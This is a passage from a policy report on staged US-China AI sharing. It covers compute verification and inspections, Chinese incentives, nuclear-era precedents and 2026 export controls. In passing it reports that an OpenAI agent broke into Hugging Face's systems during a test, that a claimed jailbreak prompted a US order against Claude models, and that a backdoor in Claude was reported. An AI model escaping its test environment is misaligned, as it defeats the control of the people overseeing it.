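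How much the rival would lose by giving up distillation depends on how much its developers rely on answers from American models, which is disputed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. If distillation supplies much of that diffusion, a rival that gives it up will take longer to catch up. If the rival steals the weights themselves and the leader doesn't notice, however, the leader will assume the rival is complying.

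### Declared data centres and inspections

The leader could check other information against a list of the rival's AI data centres. American officials could also use the list to see where their export controls had failed, and American military planners could use it to choose targets. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, which would make later inspections less alarming.

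Large omissions from the list would be fairly easy to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI tried to catalogue the largest sites from public sources and located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Intelligence agencies can surely do better, but a rival would still have a good chance of hiding a few thousand chips.

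Inspectors could begin work soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which rates 20 ways of checking or controlling AI chips, counts physical inspection among the few that governments could use today. It adds that visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding inspections, which combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, nevertheless argues that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet.

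That substitution burdens the rival most, because an inspector remembers what he has seen, while a computer at the neutral data centre can erase its memory after a test. Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors examine the data there and report only whether the rival has complied. In an extreme case, the assessors might then have to live in isolation for years, which the researchers think would rarely be workable. There are milder precedents, such as Microsoft and Huawei letting governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms.

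Interviews with staff and schemes to protect whistleblowers also need little new technology. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists them among six partly independent layers of verification. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to their government. An engineer would probably stay silent if the government could punish their family.

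### Limits on large training runs

A cap on training runs limits how much computation a developer may use to train one model. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty to prevent superintelligence includes such a cap and would enforce it by tracking AI chips. The leader would have to confirm that the rival was using its declared chips as it said and had no undeclared ones.

For the first task, engineers have suggested devices that tap the network cables between chips or measure the power the chips draw. A trusted computer could then rerun samples of the declared work to check whether the results matched. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade methods that rely on chips or attached devices until researchers solve a long list of problems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one set of tests in which software recognised AI training from power, network and chip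 data with 95% accuracy, but nobody had systematically tested it against operators who disguised their work.

Work on that problem has started. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a single type of Nvidia processor, including some taken while training was hidden within ordinary use of a model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so the two governments would not need a chip they both trust. Neither method is close to a system that inspectors could install across a country.

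Estimates of how long it will take to make verification possible vary with the method. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Monitoring devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design and build, while new features inside the chip would take years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a meter inside the chip, then about four more years before enough chips carried one, for a total of about five and a half to eight years.

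The Oxford researchers were fairly hopeful while assuming that developers could spread one training run across many small sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as dangerous models need less computation. Both can be right, since monitors at a declared site can't detect what happens in a building that no inspector has found.

Some critics think the approach borrows too much from nuclear treaties. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument detects what harm an AI model could do. NIPP, an American defence policy institute, argues that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability that rests on chips,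 factories, talent and energy. The objection is much stronger against a promise about how the rival will use a model than against a cap on computation, since people can count chips and measure electricity.

Staged sharing needs the rival to promise not to misuse the AI it receives. For agreements in which one state transfers AI resources to another, Harack and colleagues expect five more years of work to improve verification only marginally, because the sender must still judge whether it can tolerate misuse. With better verification, the leader could learn how the rival trains its own models, but not what the rival would do with the leader's models.

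### Why Beijing might decline

Chinese officials and scholars who favour cooperation have mostly asked for things other than American models. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao prefers small steps to a grand bargain, but the steps are exchanges on safety testing, exercises that simulate AI failures, shared terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Xiao wants to manage risk separately from the competition over capabilities, whereas staged sharing would tie the two together by offering capabilities as a reward for good conduct.

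The official position is similar. Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October Wang Yi called on the two countries to discuss globally applicable rules jointly. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman described the new dialogue as resting on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and wanted the United Nations to play a central role. A programme in which Washington sets the steps and grades the rival's behaviour seems unlikely to meet that description.

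Beijing also has practical reasons to distrust API access. One is that Washington could cut it off. MacCarthy calls Washington's power to withdraw models through export controls a "kill switch", and argues that its discovery will make other countries reluctant to give up Chinese models. Another is suspicion of the software itself. According to Xiao, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. After that report, Beijing would find it awkward to recommend American accounts to its own laboratories, whether or not the flaw was deliberate.

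The antibiotic laboratory could not sign up without Beijing's permission. China reviews AI models before companies may offer them to the public, mainly to control the models' answers, and MacCarthy reports that it has approved no American model. Beijing would have to approve one or make an exception for research. An exception seems easier, because an American developer that changed its model to satisfy Chinese censors would face trouble at home.

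Chinese companies already give away the weights of strong models. According to Xiao, the release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley because it came so close to the American frontier. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* presents cheap, capable open models as one of China's contributions. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of companies' use of AI through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. American firms such as Airbnb and DoorDash use them. If the leader withheld an American model's weights until the model was no longer dangerous, a Chinese laboratory might already offer an equally good model for free.

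Conditions could make the offer worse. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, uses the political scientist William Norris's account of when economic pressure works:

- The state that applies the pressure must need the trade less than the target does.
- The target must be unable to get the same thing elsewhere.
- The demand must be small enough for the target to afford.

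The essay argues that American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions, and that the controls made Beijing more determined to be self-reliant. Staged sharing is an offer rather than a punishment, but it depends on similar leverage. API access to an ordinary model fails the second condition because Chinese models can replace it. A demand to open military data centres would fail the third. If the government setting a long series of requirements was still restricting China's access to chips, Beijing could reasonably see the offer as a friendlier form of containment.

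### Why it might accept

The best American models are still better than China's. Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's top models trailed by several months or more across a wide range of tests. China would gain most from access to American models in work where small differences in ability matter, such as long scientific projects or finding flaws in software.

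The rival may want computing power more than the models. Chan says that export controls and a lack of capital limit the chips available to Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. With API access, the model runs on the American provider's chips. A weight transfer includes no chips, so the rival has to run the model on its own limited supply. A single laboratory may prefer the weights because it would keep them permanently, but a government short of chips might get more from a generous, dependable API service. Hosted deployment could offer some of both benefits if the leader supplied the machines.

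Shared danger gives Beijing a reason to cooperate on safety, though not necessarily to use American models. Xiao points out that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agent that got into Hugging Face's systems during a test. China would also benefit from a model that could find weaknesses in its power grid before an attacker did, which may explain the interest in Claude Mythos Preview in Singapore. But Chinese engineers using such a model over an API would reveal those weaknesses to the American provider, unless it could not read their questions. The leader, meanwhile, would worry that the engineers were looking for flaws in American networks.

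Status could influence the decision either way. In May, Bessent called the two countries "two AI superpowers", according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*, and China already takes part in the talks as an equal. An offer that put China on probation would take away some of that status. An ordinary commercial contract might be easier to accept, because a paying customer does not have to admit that its trustworthiness is being tested. The People's Daily commentary is also positive about Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD doing business with Chinese companies.

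### When the two sides value a step differently

The United States once considered giving Pakistan technology to keep its nuclear weapons secure. According to Harack and colleagues, Pakistan's government worried that the technology might let the United States stop it from using its own weapons, and nobody found a way to resolve that doubt. A rival would have the same worry about a hosted model that stops working when its keys expire.

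Even without such fears, different valuations can shrink an exchange in which both sides behave fairly. Suppose the leader opens API accounts, which it values at 8. The rival values them at 4 and responds with incident reports that it considers worth 4. The leader values the reports at only 2, so it takes a next step that it considers worth 2, and the rival values that step at 1. Each side has returned as much as it believes it received, yet the leader's concessions have shrunk from 8 to 2 in one round. To keep concessions level, each side would have to return twice what it thought it had received.

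Osgood's rules offer some protection, since they tell the first side to continue at about the same level of risk even if the response is disappointing. Staged sharing loses much of that protection because the next step depends on an adequate response. It would help if the two sides discussed beforehand which responses each would value, without the leader demanding any particular one. Xiao, for example, asks governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks. Washington might see that restraint as a minor courtesy and Beijing as a real concession.

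A trade can also be possible when each side gives up something the other values more. With invented numbers again, suppose the leader loses 2 by providing API access and the rival gains 3. If the rival loses 2 by closing the resellers and the leader gains 5, both benefit from the exchange. Inspections of training sites are harder to trade for. If the rival would lose 10 from them and the leader would gain 8, the rival will not accept them in return for API access. The model weights might be worth 12 to the rival, enough for it to accept inspections, but if handing them over does the leader 20 in expected harm, the leader will refuse.

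Gan reaches a related result in a model of an agreement to pause frontier AI. Cooperation can hold only if the burden of the monitoring needed to deter cheating is no greater than either country's gain, so the country that gains less sets the limit on monitoring. A similar limit probably applies to staged sharing. If Beijing gains little from API access, it will accept little monitoring at that stage, however valuable Washington thinks the access is.

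China's open models show how easily a concession can go unrecognised. Beijing could argue that its companies have been giving Americans their weights for years, and that it is Washington's turn to offer something. Washington is unlikely to agree, because it sees many of those models as a security risk and the product of distillation. MacCarthy says China is now moving to keep its most capable models closed, though other reporting has yet to confirm this. If he is right, Beijing would now be giving something up by continuing to publish weights, but they would still be a poor return for an American offer, because American officials are considering whether to ban the models.

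## What happened when earlier leaders offered to share a decisive technology?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand the technology to an international body in stages. Moscow objected to the order of the stages, because the two governments disagreed over who should give something up first. In 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share missile defence with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him. American experts had more success sharing ways to keep nuclear weapons safe, though only with some rivals.

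### The plan of 1946

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI. It traces the idea of a staged process to November 1945, when Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, sent a plan to the secretary of state. Countries would first exchange basic science. They would then admit inspectors and gradually trade information about their raw materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. A State Department version a month later allowed each stage to begin before the previous one was complete.

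The most detailed plan followed in March 1946, when five consultants to the State Department wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants assumed that inspections alone could not stop a country from misusing its own atomic plants, so they wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous plant itself. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, which the Authority would supply with "denatured" fuel that supposedly could not be used in a bomb.

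*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treats knowledge and physical facilities separately. Knowledge would come out in categories:

- The United Nations commission that was to negotiate the plan would get enough theory to understand it, and almost no practical know-how.
- The Authority would get everything known about a field, such as mining, when it started work in that field.
- Research on weapons could stay secret until the Authority took it up, perhaps much later.

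A committee of seven scientists had already sorted American atomic secrets into those to release at once, those to release eventually, and those to keep until effective international control existed. The consultants found that the negotiators would need about a third of the items in the second group and none in the third.

The consultants insisted only that control of raw materials come first, because nothing else would work without it. Plants, stockpiles and bombs would follow on a schedule that governments would negotiate. Their order would affect whether countries accepted the plan, but not whether it worked. The same distinction would help in planning staged AI sharing. Attestation has to work before the leader can send sealed weights abroad, but the length of the API stage can be negotiated.

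The consultants admitted that a country acting in bad faith could use the early disclosures to speed up its own bomb programme, perhaps by a year or so or not at all. They accepted this risk because the United States would still have the plants and the bombs if the plan failed partway through.

Once the transition was over, the Authority's plants would be in many countries, so no country would gain much by seizing those on its own soil. A seizure would also alert the others, who could respond before the country that seized the plants had built many weapons. Hosted deployment on the rival's territory is similar, except that soldiers who extract the weights from a seized site have the finished product at once. The plan also relied on denaturing fuel in a way that people at the time believed was possible, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that it is not. A leader relying on sealed enclaves could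 be making a similar mistake.

### Who would be exposed first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan and let him change it. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He wanted violators punished swiftly, without a Soviet veto in the Security Council, and a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a plan that reversed the order of steps.

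| Plan | Early steps | When the American bombs would go |
|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | Exchange of basic science, then inspections | At the end |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Some theory, then control of raw materials | Late, on a schedule still to be negotiated |
| Baruch, June 1946 | Survey of Soviet resources | At the end |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | A treaty banning atomic weapons | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

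Under the sequence Baruch proposed, Moscow would have carried most of the risk in the interim. Inspectors would have learned where its uranium and laboratories were, which would have helped an attacker, and several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Meanwhile the United States could have gone on making bombs, and *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the plan allowed that. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made much the same criticism. He said the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

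Gromyko's proposed sequence would have put the risk on the United States, because it would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could be sure that Soviet scientists were not building their own.

Zaidi and Dafoe describe Baruch's sequence as a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington would give up so little at first that it could stop partway and lose almost nothing. A leader that starts with API access also gives up little at first, so the rival could see the offer as a way for the leader to collect information and then withdraw.

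### Why the plan failed

The commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a less one-sided order of steps would have made the plan succeed. Historians think Stalin was set on having his own bomb after August 1945 and would not have tolerated foreign inspectors. Four decades later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

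Many American officials did not want a deal either. They thought the bomb helped them in diplomacy and might be needed to defend Europe. Baruch's team supported international control only if the United States had to make no substantial compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes would have been enough, and think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They caution that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

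The 1946 negotiations are a poor test of whether sharing in stages can build trust, because neither government was committed to completing the stages. They do show how a staged plan can attract insincere support. Some officials could back API access for a rival because they expect never to have to share the model weights.

### The test of August 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, thirty-eight months after Baruch's speech. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the talks had dragged on without result until then. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency was not founded until 1957.

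Most American planners had expected the monopoly to last longer. Bush and the chemist James Conant came close, warning in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was about a year too short. But the consultants of 1946 wrote of "five to twenty years", and one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought crude industry and poor uranium would hold the Soviets back.

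The United States was also losing its lead through channels that no negotiator controlled. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed secrets from the American project to Moscow. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb. Groves supported publication, partly to define what people could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation, and the book helped Soviet scientists in early 1946, when they were struggling to build a reactor and separate uranium. While diplomats argued over releasing theory in categories, the Soviet Union was already using some of it. Covert accounts and distillation could undermine a careful schedule for sharing AI in the same way.

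The planned sequence might have failed even if the Soviet Union had agreed to it. Suppose governments had agreed on a treaty by the end of 1946, spent a year ratifying it and given the Authority two years to take control of the world's uranium. The Soviet test would still have come before the United States handed over its first plant, unless the treaty had stopped Soviet work at the start. A leader that allows for a long transition therefore has to decide what the rival's own programme may do in the meantime, which staged sharing, as defined here, does not specify.

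The end of the American nuclear monopoly did not make agreement easy either. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the United States and the Soviet Union might have agreed more easily on a symmetrical bargain if they had been equally strong. But the American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and passed 10,000 warheads by 1959. The test ban of 1963 came after that build-up.

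### Reagan's offer and the milk factories

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for shooting down ballistic missiles, partly from space. The Soviet government feared that a country with such a shield could strike first and survive the retaliation. Reagan offered to share the system when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in November 1985, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

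Reagan tried again eleven months later, at Reykjavik. *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), the American record of his talk with Gorbachev on the afternoon of 11 October, shows him proposing a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of missile defence as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. As proof of good faith, he said that when only America had the bomb, it could have dictated to the world but had offered to turn its weapons over to international control, and Gorbachev then went on to his next question.

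Later that afternoon Gorbachev said he could not take the idea of sharing seriously. He said the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories, so sharing its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution", which was not going to happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not receive the benefits. Gorbachev said he doubted that Reagan knew what the project contained.

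The order of steps gave Gorbachev another reason to doubt the offer. *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), the Soviet record, quotes the last American proposal. Both countries would promise to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, for ten years. Over that decade they would destroy their ballistic missiles, and afterwards either could deploy defences. The Soviet Union would have given up its main deterrent by 1996 in return for a system that did not yet exist, promised by a president who would leave office in January 1989. The Clinton administration closed the SDI programme in 1993, and no shared shield was built.

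Disbelief in the offer to share may not have decided the summit's outcome. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on space-based defences to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan wanted to be free to test them elsewhere. Gorbachev also told Reagan that SDI did not worry him militarily, since the Soviet Union would respond in a different way, though he had reason to say so whether or not it was true. Both sides later judged the meeting more favourably. The Los Angeles Times (1996) quotes George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, calling it a "conceptual breakthrough". The two countries agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles in 1987, so an offer that nobody believes need not prevent agreement on other matters.

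Still, Gorbachev's reply shows the problem with promising the last step before taking the first. Selling a milk factory would have posed almost no military risk to the United States. It would not have proved much, since a president who meant to keep missile defence to himself could have sold milk factories too, but refusing to sell one made the larger promise look absurd. A leader that promised model weights in five years while denying the antibiotic laboratory an ordinary account would invite the same reply. Opening the account would remove the simplest reason to dismiss the promise, though it would not make the promise credible.

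Reagan's wording was also ambiguous. Sharing the *benefits* of a defence could mean handing over the designs or protecting the other country with a system that Americans controlled. Staged sharing at least separates the two, since a state can share the benefits of AI through API access before it shares the technology itself by transferring the weights.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s American engineers were fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been as disastrous for Americans as an unauthorised American one, so some officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too. That December, about six months after Kennedy's order, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton,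 described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear it. American scientists also raised it with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings. The Americans explained the principle, left Soviet engineers to design their own locks, and asked for nothing in return.

Chinese experts were interested in similar technology in the 1990s, but the Clinton administration decided against sharing it for fear of revealing too much about American weapons. Pakistan never got American locks either, though the United States helped it guard its arsenal in other ways. But after the Soviet Union broke up, American weapons laboratories worked inside Russia for two decades, helping to secure warheads and nuclear material with systems far more complicated than the lock McNaughton had described.

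Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, compares such cases in his 2024 article *Keep Your Enemies Safer*. He argues that the outcome depends on how complex the technology is as well as on the leader's willingness to help. A simple idea can be shared in a speech or a conversation, but a complex system involves tacit knowledge, which engineers learn by working together and cannot fully write down. Sharing it therefore requires long and trusting contact between specialists from both countries. American and Soviet weapons scientists had started to build such contact by 1988, when they measured each other's underground nuclear tests, but American and Chinese weapons scientists had much less.

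Another possible explanation is political. In 1992 Russia was poor, its nuclear material was badly guarded, and Congress was willing to pay for help. China was stable and growing stronger, and in 1999 a congressional committee accused it of stealing American warhead designs. That accusation ended the cooperation between American and Chinese weapons laboratories. The two explanations are hard to separate because governments that distrust each other also keep their scientists apart, and there are few cases to compare.

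Contact with China on civilian nuclear matters lasted longer. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that China came late to the field and was eager to learn from the Americans, who led in every part of it. He dates the start of scientific cooperation to the political opening of the early 1970s. In 2016, the two governments opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has since derailed official engagement, although experts from both countries met unofficially at the centre in July 2026.

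RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) takes the locks as a precedent for AI and stresses that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But it warns that help with AI safety could also advance China's AI capabilities. A coded lock makes a warhead harder to misuse without making the explosion any bigger, whereas training a model to follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. The paper suggests that protocols for managing risk and reporting incidents may be the safer subject for cooperation.

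The locks are the most encouraging precedent of the three, but they support sharing safeguards much better than they support sharing the models themselves.

### Where nuclear technology differs from AI models

In 1946 the United States could give away theory and keep its advantage. The consultants wrote that even a country with all the theoretical knowledge would need a major programme "surely lasting many years" to make bombs, and that America's position would rest on "material things". Model weights do not fit this division, because they are both information and the finished product. A country with one usable copy can make as many more as it likes, which it could not do with a stolen bomb. The tacit knowledge Ding describes offers little protection here, since a rival with capable engineers can run a model without being taught. The closest equivalent to Oak Ridge, the great uranium plant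 in Tennessee, is the supply of advanced chips, which the leader would keep after a weight transfer.

Ownership has also changed. The government had built the bomb, so Truman could offer its plants to the world without asking shareholders. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies now do most of the work on AI and will probably continue to, whatever governments decide. A president who promised the rival a set of weights would have to buy them from a company or force it to hand them over. Companies can also sell access abroad or publish weights before diplomats act. AI already earns money across the economy, while the commercial value of atomic energy was mostly speculative in 1946. AI's commercial value makes access a more attractive offer, but it also makes it harder to put every dangerous use under one international owner.

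Governments also have a harder time seeing a rival's progress in AI, and the technology's dangers, than they did with nuclear weapons. The 1949 Soviet test left radioactive traces that American aircraft picked up within days, so Washington soon knew that its monopoly was over. A rival could train an AI model as good as the leader's without disclosing it. People in 1946 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and Zaidi and Dafoe contrast that with the accident risks of AI, which seemed subtle or fantastic when they wrote in 2021. The break-in at Hugging Face this summer has made such risks easier to picture, though its scale was very different from Hiroshima's.

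The pace of progress matters most for sharing in stages. A bomb built in 1946 was still a formidable weapon in 1949, and once a country can retaliate after any attack, further bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no comparable point at which further advances in AI would add little. An AI model also loses much of its value when a better one appears. Baruch's negotiators had thirty-eight months before the Soviet Union caught up, and a leader whose rival trails by less than a year would have to finish much sooner.

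## What have the United States and China done so far?

By early December 2026, the United States had not offered China any of the three stages of sharing. American developers began blocking Chinese users in 2024, and during 2026 the US government restricted two named models and then the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In the same months, the two governments agreed to warn each other about AI accidents and, according to the American side, to keep humans in charge of major military action.

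### API access

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. China had never been on its list of supported countries, but many developers there had been using the API anyway. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, said that eligible Chinese customers could still use them there. Anthropic also excluded China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. It argued that such companies could distil its models and that Chinese law can force them to cooperate with the intelligence services.

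These exclusions apply regardless of how a customer behaves. If the antibiotic laboratory belonged to a Chinese drug company and operated from Singapore, it could not get an account, however well it or the Chinese government behaved. A developer has good reason to prefer such a rule, since finding out who owns a customer is much easier than judging what the customer is doing, but the rule gives Beijing no reason to change its behaviour.

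On Friday 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most capable models. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not easily sort users by nationality on a service that many customers share, so it switched both models off for everyone that night, three days after launching Fable 5. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, meaning a way around the model's safeguards, and a well-known figure had claimed on 10 June to have found one. The company called the order disproportionate. By several accounts, the order was the first American export control aimed at particular models rather than at chips. Anthropic restored the models some weeks later.

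Chinese laboratories had no official access to lose, so the order had little direct effect on them. But a customer in London or Tokyo lost both models overnight because of something a stranger had posted online, and a rival that accepted API access would face the same risk. Staged sharing depends on the rival believing that good conduct will keep its account open. After June, the leader would have to say in advance what else could close it, and even then the rival might not believe the list was complete.

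### Hosted deployment and rented chips

There is no public sign that the US government has considered letting Chinese laboratories use an American model at a sealed site, but it has regulated the computing power such a site would need.

American rules already kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Chinese companies rented time on them in other countries. An Associated Press story on WPXI, *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, says they used data centres in Southeast Asia to train increasingly capable models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the customer. A briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the November 2026 rule a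 significant exception to that advice.

BIS announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect on the 19th. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", or TPP. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under an American arms embargo. A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the rule's threshold equals roughly 750 H100s.

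Several provisions make the rule hard to evade. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator cannot stay under the threshold by splitting work among sites that share resources as one system. An operator that starts serving Chinese companies years after the chips arrived also needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. If an operator will not say who its customers are, the exporter must assume that serving them requires a licence, according to WilmerHale. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The one notable exception is for software that only ranks or recommends things, such as products on a shopping site.

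For training frontier models, 750 H100s provide very little computing power. At 40% of their top speed for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, they would need about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a scale American officials have used to identify the most advanced models. Answering questions takes much less computing. If a large model needs 16 chips, 750 chips can run more than 45 copies of it, each serving many users at once. A provider could open a small hosted site for the antibiotic laboratory and a good number of others without reaching the threshold. The site would probably have to be inside a larger data centre with other customers, because BIS maintains that an older rule can require a licence when one Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing.

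A larger site in a third country would need permission. The November rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that they will be diverted to China. American companies can avoid this requirement by filing monthly reports, but WilmerHale notes that the limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to them. Without these restrictions, Singapore, where the think-tank representative asked for Claude Mythos Preview, would be an obvious place for a site that both governments could accept.

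The rule is not a ban, since BIS will consider applications case by case (National Law Review, 2026). An administration that wanted to try hosted deployment could grant a licence and attach conditions about customers and records. For now, the rule is meant to restrict sharing. It may not last in its present form. BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access, but Congress has not done so, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

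American policy loosened in one respect during the year. In January, BIS moved applications to sell China the Nvidia H200, and less advanced chips, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The Federal Register text requires that there be enough of the chips for American buyers, that sales to China not take factory capacity from those buyers, that the recipient show adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. These conditions protect American supply and security, but none depends on what the Chinese government does about AI. China has bought few of the chips. In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's wish to build its own chips.

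The United States has treated the United Arab Emirates very differently. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, began cutting its ties with Chinese suppliers, and in April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in it. In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with OpenAI among its first users. That November the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. This is among the closest American policy has come to sharing AI in stages. But the Emirates is a partner with no realistic prospect of overtaking the United States, and Washington rewarded it partly for keeping its distance from China.

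### Model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have made graded access part of American law. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, says the rule aimed to give advanced models and large clusters of chips to countries and companies willing to accept safety and security measures. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies faced few limits, most of the world could buy chips up to a cap, and China and other countries under an arms embargo were in the lowest tier.

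It also created the first American export control on model weights as a class, under the code 4E091. The control covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to most of the world, and BIS would normally have refused one for China. A companion provision extended the control to weights produced abroad with American chips. The control exempted weights that a developer had published for anyone to download.

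Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 formally removed the tiers, the control on weights and the companion provision, according to National Law Review.

American export rules therefore no longer list frontier model weights as a controlled category, but some general controls remain. A company still needs a licence to supply anything the rules cover, even an ordinary item, if it knows the item will help make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or will go to Chinese military intelligence. It also needs a licence to supply Chinese firms on the US government's list of restricted companies. Officials can act against a named model when they see a danger, as they did with the June order.

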